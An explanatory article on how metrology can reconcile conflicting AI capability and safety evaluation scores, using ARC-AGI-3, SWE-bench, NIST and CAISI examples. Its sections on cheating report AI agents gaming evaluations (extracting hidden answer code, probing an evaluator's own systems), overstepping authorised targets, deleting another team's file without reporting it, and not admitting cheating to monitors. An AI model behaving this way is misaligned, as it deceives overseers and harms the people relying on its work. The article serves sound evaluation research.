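# Reconciling conflicting AI capability and safety evaluation results

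## How AI models are evaluated and how measurements are combined

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which an AI model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that built the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both on the same games and at the model's highest reasoning setting. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software and 98.6% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

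An evaluation tests what an AI model can do (its capability), what it tends to do (its propensity) or how well its safeguards hold. Several organisations now evaluate the same models, and their results do not always agree. Physical scientists have had this problem for much longer, and metrology, the science of measurement, has methods for combining conflicting results into a single value with an uncertainty. Whether those methods suit AI models depends a good deal on how evaluation scores are produced.

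### How an evaluation produces a score

AI evaluations follow much the same steps whoever runs them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes these steps in order. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provides an example. It covers a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download.

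The evaluator first chooses the tasks. In one set CAISI used, SWE-bench Verified, the model has to solve 489 real problems from 12 open-source repositories by changing the code. Such tasks are meant to represent a broader skill, in this case software engineering, and they can be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another coding test, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

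Scores also depend on the prompt, the text that presents each task and sets the form of the answer. For mathematics problems, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it.

The harness is the code that runs a model on a test and grades its answers. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that more than two dozen harnesses exist and that scores for nominally identical evaluations can differ by up to 20 percentage points. CAISI used Inspect, a software framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

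Repairing code takes many steps, so the model also needs a scaffold: software that lets it act as an agent, with prompts, tools and a control loop. CAISI chose a simple design called ReAct, in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads what comes back and goes round again until it submits an answer or exhausts its budget. On SWE-bench Verified the budget was 500,000 weighted tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. CAISI counts output tokens in full and input tokens at a steep discount.)

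The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores came from the scaffold, which is part of what ARC Prize calls the "harness", its term for all of the software. The standard version carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other version preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same problem earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. OpenAI stands to gain from the higher scores, but ARC Prize's own later runs are consistent with its explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet also accepts such settings as fair, as long as they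 are general-purpose and available to every customer.

Model access covers which version of a model the evaluator tests, whose servers run it and what settings it uses. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, in a compressed 8-bit form that Z.ai seems to serve to users, with thinking set to the maximum. It accessed the American models through cloud services and, for the capability tests, had the developers' system-level safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Any of these choices can change a score, and published results seldom disclose them. In a database of about 230,000 results, IBM Research and its partners found that model providers named the platform serving the model 2% of the time and gave settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, less than 25% of the time.

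Grading may mean running the model's code against hidden tests, comparing a short answer with a key, or asking a second language model to judge a long answer. The choice of grading rule can greatly change the result. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours when attempts with cheating were excluded, and more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

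Finally, evaluators average scores over tasks, and usually over several attempts at each task. If a model solves a task in 30% of independent attempts, its mean score on that task is 30%. Under pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, its expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Evaluators use the two rules for different purposes.

Elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show its full capability, affects most of these steps. An evaluator may rewrite prompts or adjust settings many times before the final run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises making these changes using one subset of the tasks and reporting results from a separate subset, because a prompt tuned on the reported tasks would inflate the model's score.

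### Who evaluates, and what rests on the results

Developers test their own models and publish scores when they release them. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI work for their governments, while METR and Epoch AI are independent. Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs public tests on many models with its own Inspect-based code. According to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, so more models will have several results to compare.

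These organisations often agree on simple tests. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the scores it had obtained itself, and found no significant differences. Because Epoch AI's scores had a standard error of 2–3 points, it could only detect differences of at least about 4 to 6 points. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's reported result on the hardest part of GPQA. Scores agree less on tests that need a scaffold. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks the likely reason is differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget.

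The choice of tests also affects results. CAISI (2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to an American model released about eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, it performed similarly to models about two months old.

Decisions about safety precautions depend on such numbers. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, describes risk assessments as a way to determine whether a system crosses a threshold that demands action. Many of these thresholds are capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach it, but could not base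 that judgement on its own measurement because the estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### Measured values, uncertainties and the weighted average

A metrologist first defines the measurand, the exact quantity to be measured, such as the mass of a particular cylinder at a particular temperature. The result has two parts, a measured value x and a standard uncertainty u, which expresses the doubt about x as one standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve and u accounts for all of them, a measured value falls within one u of the true value about 68% of the time and within two u about 95% of the time.

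AI evaluators increasingly report in the same form. CAISI gives GLM-5.2's score on SWE-bench Verified as 75.3 ± 2.0. For n tasks that a model either passes or fails, with a fraction p passed, the usual formula for the standard uncertainty is

u = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.753 and n = 489, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is 0.0195, or 2.0 percentage points, which matches CAISI's figure. The ± 2.0 therefore accounts for chance in which tasks were included in the set. It doesn't account for the effects of prompt, scaffold and budget, which CAISI suspects lowered its scores.

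The ± sign also varies in meaning. CAISI puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 ± 28 on a combined capability scale. The 28 is the half-width of a 95% interval, so the standard uncertainty is 28/1.96, or about 14. Anyone combining results first has to convert the ± figures to the same measure of uncertainty.

Now suppose that two laboratories measure one quantity and obtain x₁ with uncertainty u₁ and x₂ with uncertainty u₂. A plain average would give the cruder measurement as much say as the finer one. Give the first result a share w instead, and the second a share 1 − w. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average (its standard uncertainty squared) is

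w²u₁² + (1 − w)²u₂².

This is smallest when w = u₂²/(u₁² + u₂²), which amounts to weighting each result by 1/u². For any number of results, the weighted average and its standard uncertainty are

x̄ = Σ(xᵢ/uᵢ²) / Σ(1/uᵢ²)

u(x̄) = 1/√( Σ(1/uᵢ²) ).

Suppose the first laboratory finds a mass of 100.2 g with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 g, and the second finds 100.5 g with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 g. The weights are 1/0.1² = 100 and 1/0.2² = 25. The weighted average is (100 × 100.2 + 25 × 100.5)/125 = 100.26 g, and its standard uncertainty is 1/√125, about 0.09 g. This is slightly smaller than the first laboratory's uncertainty because the second measurement adds some information.

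If the second result were 101.2 g and everything else stayed the same, the average would be 100.4 g. Its standard uncertainty would still be 0.09 g, because the formula for u(x̄) uses only the stated uncertainties, not the distance between the results. But the two laboratories would now differ by 1.0 g, while the standard uncertainty of their difference is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22 g. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in 100,000 pairs of results. Almost certainly, one of the laboratories has made an error that its stated uncertainty leaves out, or the two have weighed different things, and an uncertainty of 0.09 g on the average is far too small.

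### Why physical scientists needed rules for disagreement

National metrology institutes keep their countries' standards of mass, length, time and other quantities. The American one, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is also CAISI's parent body. Since 1999 the institutes have recognised one another's calibration certificates under a formal arrangement based on comparisons. In each comparison, institutes measure the same object, or samples of the same material, and the organisers work out a reference value. Sometimes one institute's result is far from the rest, and the organisers must decide whether to count it towards the reference value and what uncertainty to assign to that value.

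Particle physicists also have to reconcile conflicting measurements. Their experiments can take years, so they can't simply repeat them when two results conflict. Other physicists still need values for their calculations, and the Particle Data Group, an international collaboration, has published tables of recommended values since the 1950s. The lifetime of a free neutron is a well-known case of conflicting results. Experiments that count the decays in a beam of neutrons give about 888 seconds, while experiments that count the neutrons left in a trap give about 878. The gap is around four times its standard uncertainty.

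The rules that grew out of this work rest on different assumptions about what went wrong. If every laboratory has understated its uncertainty by a similar factor, it makes sense to multiply the uncertainty of the average by the Birge ratio, a number computed from the scatter of the results. If each laboratory has its own hidden offset, it is better to estimate how much laboratories vary and add that to every result's uncertainty. A result from a faulty measurement can be left out if someone shows the fault. If the causes are known, an error budget lists each one with its size and gives a rule for combining them.

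Little of this has been applied to AI. Song and colleagues name metrology for AI risk assessment as a research priority because, they argue, current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They think better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins and help identify capability thresholds more precisely. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar criticism of the field, but also gives reasons to doubt that it can adopt the methods of physics unchanged. Evaluators infer capabilities from indirect signs such as test scores, whereas a balance measures mass directly. AI systems also change as developers retrain them, and competence in one setting may not appear in another. Perrier therefore proposes combining metrology with psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits.

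Whether a rule for handling discordant measurements applies to AI evaluations depends on the rule's assumptions. All of these rules assume that the results measure the same quantity, which is often the hardest assumption to justify for AI scores. The plain average of GPT-6 Astra's scores with two versions of the software is about 81%, which the model did not score with either version.

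## Whether two evaluations measure the same quantity

A steel block that is 100 millimetres long at 20 °C is about 0.01 millimetres longer at 30 °C. Two good laboratories that measured it at those temperatures would disagree by far more than their stated uncertainties, and neither would have made a mistake. Length standards therefore specify a temperature, which makes the temperature part of the definition of the quantity being measured. The laboratory that measured at 30 °C can still contribute its result, because it can calculate the length at 20 °C from steel's known rate of expansion.

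AI evaluators generally can't calculate what a model would have scored with a different prompt, scaffold or budget, so they have to run the test again to find out. Before combining two scores, they therefore need to check whether the test conditions were similar enough for both scores to measure the same quantity.

### Why an average needs a shared measurand

Suppose that one evaluator's test would give the value θ₁ if its random errors averaged out, and that another's would give θ₂. The weighted average of their two results then estimates

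wθ₁ + (1 − w)θ₂, where w is the first result's share of the weight.

If θ₁ and θ₂ are equal, the weighted average estimates the same number whatever w is, and the weights affect only its precision. If θ₁ and θ₂ differ, the number it estimates depends on the weights. The weights depend on the stated uncertainties, which depend largely on how many tasks each evaluator ran.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 98.6% with the adapted version. If the standard uncertainty were 2 points for the first score and 4 points for the second, the weighted average would be 69.9%. With the uncertainties swapped, it would be 91.4%. The model and both scores are the same, so the difference between the averages comes entirely from how much testing each set-up received.

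### What has to match

The conditions that two evaluators need to hold fixed depend on whether the evaluation tests a capability, a propensity or a safeguard. The table lists them for each case.

| | Capability | Propensity | Safeguard strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Same weights, numerical precision and reasoning setting | The same, since further training can change behaviour without changing skill | Same model and same version of the filters around it |
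| Safeguards | Usually off, so that refusals don't hide skill | On or off, but the same for both | On, since they are what the test is about |
| Tools | Same scaffold and same access to code, files and the web | The same, with the same opportunities to misbehave | Same means of attack |
| Compute budget | Same tokens, time and attempts | Same length of run | Same budget for the attacker as well as the model |
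| Scoring rule | Same definition of success | Same definition of the behaviour and same way of detecting it | Same definition of a break, and same unit of counting |

A capability score and a safeguard score for the same model can suggest opposite conclusions about risk without conflicting. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. AISI cautions that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public deployment, where the safeguards are on.

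Two evaluations of the same attacks on models' safeguards can report very different success rates if one counts attempts and the other counts participants. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, includes figures from competitions in which people try to get models to break their rules. In these competitions, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, while 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once.

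A model's propensities depend heavily on the situation, including whether it can do the task honestly at all. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber evaluation that AISI misconfigured so that no solution existed. The model being tested tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. A task set with some impossible tasks may therefore measure a different propensity from one with none.

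### The questions in the test and the questions behind it

Even with every setting fixed, an accuracy score can refer to two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes them. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of questions that the set represents.

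The usual estimate of both is the same: the average score. The uncertainties differ. Say that a model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, and that an evaluator asks n questions k times each. Let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how erratic the model is on a single question, and let S be the variance of pᵢ from one question to another. In the simplest case, with independent attempts and randomly drawn questions, the standard uncertainties are

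u(benchmark accuracy) = √( W/(nk) )

u(generalized accuracy) = √( S/n + W/(nk) ).

The extra term S/n is there because a different draw of questions might have been easier or harder. Asking the same questions more times shrinks W/(nk) towards zero but does not change S/n, which shrinks only with more questions.

For example, on a 200-question test, a model might have a 90% chance of success on each of 100 questions and a 30% chance on each of the other 100. Its accuracy is then 60%, W is 0.15 and S is 0.09. After one attempt at each question, the standard uncertainty is 2.7 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.5 points for generalized accuracy. After ten attempts at each, these fall to 0.9 and 2.3 points.

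Suppose two evaluators each make ten attempts at every question and get 60% and 64%. If they used the same 200 questions, luck in the choice of questions affected both equally, so the gap should be judged against the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy. The difference then has a standard uncertainty of about 1.2 points. A gap as large as 4 points would arise by chance about once in a thousand comparisons, so the evaluators need to explain it. If each drew its own 200 questions from the same population, the standard uncertainty of the difference is about 3.2 points, and a 4-point gap could easily arise by chance.

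Evaluators often quote the wrong interval for this purpose. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, this suits generalized accuracy but makes intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide. CAISI used that formula to calculate the ± 2.0 on GLM-5.2's SWE-bench Verified score, so that margin is too wide for comparing the score with another evaluator's on the same 489 tasks.

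Keller and colleagues tested these ideas on results from 22 models on three benchmarks. Two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark show why an average is not enough. A set of models scored roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. On "Penguins in a Table", the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question but more between questions. To better estimate generalized accuracy, an evaluator would gain relatively more from repeated attempts on "Formal Fallacies" and from new questions for "Penguins in a Table".

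The publication also recommends a generalized linear mixed model, which treats each question's difficulty as a random draw and estimates it along with each AI model's ability. This usually gives narrower intervals but requires additional assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check.

No statistical technique can determine what the wider population of questions is. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions, the 22 models scored particularly low on chemistry, so their generalized accuracy would be lower for a population with more chemistry. Two evaluators who have different populations in mind are therefore measuring different quantities, even if they use the same questions.

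### How test settings reorder models

People often read benchmark scores as comparisons, such as "model A is safer than model B". In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined how well such comparisons hold when the settings change. They ran three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5) on five benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests.

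The researchers varied four settings, choosing values that evaluators use or might plausibly use. They tested four prompt templates, three levels of randomness in the model's output, two scoring rules, and prompts with zero, three or five worked examples. Under free-form scoring, the model writes an answer and the harness extracts a label from the text. Under likelihood scoring, the harness instead counts the candidate answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as the model's choice.

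Likelihood scoring involves no random output, so it needs only one of the three levels of randomness. CrowS-Pairs can be scored only by likelihood. That leaves 36 free-form and 12 likelihood configurations for each of the other four benchmarks, and 12 for CrowS-Pairs. With three models, the grid has 612 cells.

For two models A and B on one benchmark, let N₊ be the number of configurations in which A scores higher, N₋ the number in which B scores higher, and |C| the total number of configurations. The rank-flip rate is

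ρ = min(N₊, N₋) / |C|.

The rate is zero if neither model ever overtakes the other, and it cannot exceed 50%. For each benchmark, the table gives the rate for the least stable of the three pairs of models and the number of the six possible rankings that occurred somewhere in the grid.

| Benchmark | Flip rate, all configurations | Free-form scoring only | Likelihood scoring only | Rankings reached, out of 6 |
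|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 0% | 5 |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% | 5 |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 36.1% | 16.7% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | not possible | 25.0% | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 configurations ranked one pair of models in the opposite order from the majority. On XSTest, an evaluator could have produced any ranking of the three models by choosing the settings.

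Part of this instability comes from mixing scores that measure two different quantities. Likelihood scoring has a model pick the most likely of several given answers, which is a different task from writing one. On TruthfulQA, all 12 likelihood configurations ranked the models identically. But using a single scoring rule doesn't always make rankings stable. ToxiGen's flip rate was higher with likelihood scoring alone than with both rules together, so defining the quantity it measures would also require a fixed prompt and number of examples.

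The effects on single scores were also large. Qwen-2.5 scored from 14.0% to 69.3% on TruthfulQA, depending on the settings. With the settings fixed, scores on three subsets of the questions typically varied by 1.5 points and never by more than 3.8. The subsets overlapped, so this variation is somewhat smaller than it would be with fresh questions. With a pass mark of 50% on TruthfulQA, Mistral would have passed in 24 of the 48 configurations.

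In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5 through three widely used evaluation packages with the same nominal settings. On TruthfulQA it scored 46.0% with lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% with HELM and 67.7% with Inspect, a range of 21.7 points. On BBQ, which only HELM and Inspect cover, it scored 91.0% and 68.3% respectively, a difference of 22.7 points. With 300 questions per run, the standard uncertainty from sampling is under 3 points.

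On TruthfulQA, the packages score different things. lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answers. HELM joins each answer to the question and ranks the combined texts. Inspect shows the model lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. The packages may also have drawn different questions, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the scoring method. An evaluator couldn't correct for the choice of package by adding a constant, because HELM's score is 6 points below Inspect's on TruthfulQA and almost 23 points above it on BBQ.

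This is strong evidence that unstated settings can change what an evaluation measures, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect for the models that matter most to safety decisions. The grid covers three small models, compressed to 4 bits for consumer hardware and run on one in-house harness. The researchers selected the configurations by hand, and leaving out the most random output setting reduces the number of different rankings on XSTest from six to five. The three models were also close to one another. On ToxiGen, the choice of model accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in free-form scores, so small effects could change their order. Models that differ more in ability should swap places less often.

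A small follow-up with four configurations suggests that the spread of scores is smaller for larger models on some tests. With models of 32 and 34 billion parameters, the spread shrank to a few points or less on ToxiGen, XSTest and CrowS-Pairs. It stayed large on TruthfulQA and BBQ, and on TruthfulQA it grew from 49 points to 63 for the bigger Qwen model.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Far more capable models can still have very different scores on one test under different set-ups. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted set-up. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

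ARC Prize treats such pairs of scores as measurements of different things. Scores from the standard software compare models through the same minimal interface. Scores from the adapted software measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The foundation now publishes both scores with labels.

The earlier results for GPT-6 Astra provide a check on this reading. The gap between the two versions of the software is 36 points at the maximum reasoning setting and 80 points at the low setting (17.5% with the standard version, 98.0% with the adapted one). If both versions measured the same quantity and the standard one merely read low by a fixed amount, the gap would be about the same at both settings. The standard version's score depends heavily on how much the model reasons, while the adapted version's barely does, partly because scores so near 100% have little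 room to rise.

The gap also varies between models. When OpenAI changed the same kind of settings for its older GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose 25 points, from 13.3% to 38.3%. No one could have predicted GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted score by adding a standard correction to its 70.3%.

The two scores measure different quantities, so they don't conflict. A conflict would arise if a second evaluator ran GPT-6.2 Astra on the same games with the standard software and the same reasoning setting and got, say, 50%.

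People disagree about which score deserves attention. Constantin (2026) favors the standard set-up in the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize defends that set-up by arguing that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI recommends tests whose settings match real use, where customers have the memory features. The standard software also affects the score, because it limits what the model can remember. A company choosing a model to deploy with the memory features would learn more from the 100% score, while someone comparing developers on equal terms would want the 70.3% score.

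### Two studies of cheating

Gray Swan and the UK's AISI have both published rates at which AI agents cheat. AISI's July 2026 study found that all five models it tested cheated in its cyber evaluations, where a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules. Over 475 runs per model, the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Gray Swan's December figures were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

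These numbers might suggest that AI agents have become more honest, or that one of the studies is wrong. The studies differ in too many respects to support either conclusion:

| | AISI | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Offensive hacking within set limits | Ordinary work, in 25 scenarios |
| What counts | Going out of scope or breaking a rule to reach the goal by a shortcut | Fooling the scorer, undermining the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary |
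| Rate | Share of runs with an attempt to cheat | Share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over scenarios |

In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent has to free up space in a shared file store. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This is different from looking up the answer to a hacking puzzle, and a model could do either one without the other.

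What an evaluation measures also depends on its detection method. AISI used a language model to review each run, and treats its rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. Relying on the tested models' own admissions would have produced lower rates, since those models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done. In a separate analysis of older test data, NIST counted only successful cheating that human reviewers had confirmed. It says its figures reflect what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about how any model behaves.

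In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) tries to remove this judgement from the measurement by planting shortcuts in coding tasks, where software can reliably detect whether a model uses them. That would help two evaluators agree on a rate, but only for planted shortcuts. Efroni also varies how much the prompt reveals about the shortcuts, so the evaluators would need to keep that the same too.

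AISI's and Gray Swan's rates therefore measure different quantities. A disagreement about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more unsanctioned activity by GPT-6 Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated cyber evaluations.

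Both results can be correct, because the scenarios differ. But they can't both support a general statement about which model is more likely to overstep its limits, and OpenAI used its result as evidence for such a statement when it called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. When people use measurements of different quantities to answer the same question, the conflict is between their conclusions. Averaging the two rates wouldn't resolve it, but running both models through both sets of scenarios would at least show whether their ranking depends on the scenario.

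### The case for one underlying ability

Splitting measurands this way can go too far. Most people want to know whether a model is safe, or good at programming, not how it does on XSTest with three worked examples and a particular prompt. Every test is a sample of those broader qualities. If each combination of settings has its own measurand, results from different settings are never comparable, and nobody can learn from a test about a situation it didn't include.

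For a century, examiners have treated a pupil's mark on one paper as a sign of an ability that other papers would also reveal. The statistical models that place different AI tests on one scale rest on a similar idea. There is some evidence that it holds for propensities too. A quotation in the headline of Cawley (2026) applies it to cheating: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic research from August found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

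Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, set out what this view has to assume. In the classical theory of tests, a score is a true value plus a random error that averages to zero. They add a term for the wording of the question:

score = θ + s(x) + ε,

where θ is the model's true accuracy on the question, s(x) is the effect of the wording x, and ε is random error. Similar terms can stand for output settings and for the context in which the model works. A person's slips may average out over repeated tests. The effect of wording doesn't, because a benchmark asks the question in the same words every time. From one wording, nobody can tell a model with high accuracy and an unlucky prompt from a weaker model with a lucky one: adding 5 points to θ and taking 5 from s(x) leaves every score unchanged.

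The solution is to define θ as the average over all natural wordings, and then test a varied sample of them. Jo and Wilson did this for seven small open models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, scores on the original benchmark differed systematically from scores on the reworded versions, by up to 15 points in either direction. The effect also appeared in GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

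This answers the objection, at least for wording. An underlying accuracy can be a valid measurand if evaluators state the range of conditions it averages over and sample from that range. The average of two scores then estimates that accuracy, with an uncertainty that includes the variation between conditions.

The assumption is harder to defend for scaffolds and budgets. One natural wording of a question is about as legitimate as another, so it is reasonable to expect their effects to cancel. But a scaffold that discards a model's reasoning after every move mostly lowers the score, and an average over many scaffolds would depend on how many bad ones the evaluator included. For capability, the best score under a stated budget is often closer to what people want to know. ARC Prize's 100% and 70.3% would still not average to GPT-6.2 Astra's ability at puzzle games, because evaluators chose the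 two set-ups for their own reasons rather than at random.

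## Random error, systematic error and the error budget

Two evaluators can measure the same quantity with the same software, make no mistakes and still publish different scores. LiveMCPBench tests how well an AI agent uses a large collection of software tools. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran the model MiniMax-M2.7 on the benchmark's 95 tasks 23 times with the same set-up. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

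Rerunning a test shows how much its scores vary by chance. It doesn't reveal an error that affects every run in the same way, such as a grader that is always too strict. Metrologists record both kinds of error in an error budget.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

NIST's *TN 1297* (1994), a guide to stating measurement uncertainty, defines repeatability as how closely results agree when the procedure, observer, instrument and location stay the same and little time passes. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when some of these conditions change, and anyone who reports it has to say which ones. In AI evaluations, repeatability is how closely results agree when the same evaluator reruns the same set-up, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when the evaluator or the set-up changes. The 23 runs of LiveMCPBench measured repeatability.

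The guide also divides the error of a result into two parts:

result = value of the measurand + systematic error + random error.

If an evaluator could repeat a test endlessly under the same conditions, the average score would settle at some value. The random error of a single run is the difference between its score and that long-run average. The systematic error is the difference between the long-run average and the value of the measurand.

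Averaging more runs reduces only the random error. The mean of the 23 LiveMCPBench runs has a standard uncertainty of 5.4/√23, or 1.1 points, but it could still be far from the share of tasks that the agent really completed. When three experts reviewed the agent's work on all 95 tasks, they disagreed with the automated grader on 29.

The gap between the best and worst runs overstates the random error in a typical comparison, because it grows with the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 5.4 points, 23 runs would usually span about 21 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard uncertainty of 5.4 × √2, or 7.6 points, which is still larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

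Both the agent and the grader contribute to this variation. The agent may take different steps each time. The grader calls a language model twice for each task, first to write the criteria for success and then to judge the agent's work against them, so the same attempt could pass in one run and fail in the next. Vaghasiya and colleagues repeated the whole test each time, so their figures don't separate the two causes. An evaluator could separate them by saving one set of attempts and grading it many times.

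Repeating a grading request does not always produce a new grade. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had language models grade the same answers three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeat requests returned an exact copy of the earlier reply, because the service relaying the requests had stored it. If the copies had gone unnoticed, Anand would have concluded that the graders were perfectly consistent.

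### Where the binomial formula fails

The usual formula for the standard uncertainty of a score p from n results is the binomial standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). It assumes that the results are independent and that the tasks are a random sample from a larger population.

For LiveMCPBench, with p = 0.694 and n = 95, the formula gives 4.7 points, fairly close to the observed 5.4. But all 23 runs used the same tasks, so if results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation between runs should be the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy, √(W/n), where W measures how much the agent's result on a single task varies from run to run. This equals 4.7 points only if the agent has the same chance of success on every task. If it nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others, the scores should vary much less.

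The results on different tasks may therefore not be independent. For example, an outage in a shared tool could lower the results on many tasks in the same run. The evidence for dependence is weak, though, because a standard deviation calculated from 23 runs is uncertain by about 15%.

The formula also fails when an evaluator makes several attempts at each question and counts every attempt as a separate question. In the earlier example of a 200-question test, ten attempts at each question produce 2,000 results, and putting n = 2,000 into the formula gives 1.1 points. The correct uncertainty is 2.3 points for the wider population of questions and 0.9 points for these particular 200. To get the 2.3-point figure, the evaluator can average the ten attempts at each question, take the standard deviation of the 200 averages and divide it by √200.

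Questions also often come in groups. Several may refer to the same passage of text, and the hundreds of problems in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 code repositories. A model that copes badly with one repository may fail many of its problems, so each extra problem from that repository adds less information than a problem from a new one. If every group has m questions and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error becomes

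u = √( p(1 − p)/n ) × √( 1 + (m − 1)ρ ).

For a score of 70% on 500 questions, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points. If the questions come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the standard error rises to 3.0 points. The larger figure applies to conclusions about new groups, such as repositories outside the test.

### How an error budget works

The usual rules for an error budget come from ISO's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*, which metrologists have used for decades. The evaluator first corrects the result for every systematic error of known size, then gives each remaining source of error a standard uncertainty and combines these uncertainties. The guide gained a new part with worked examples in July 2026.

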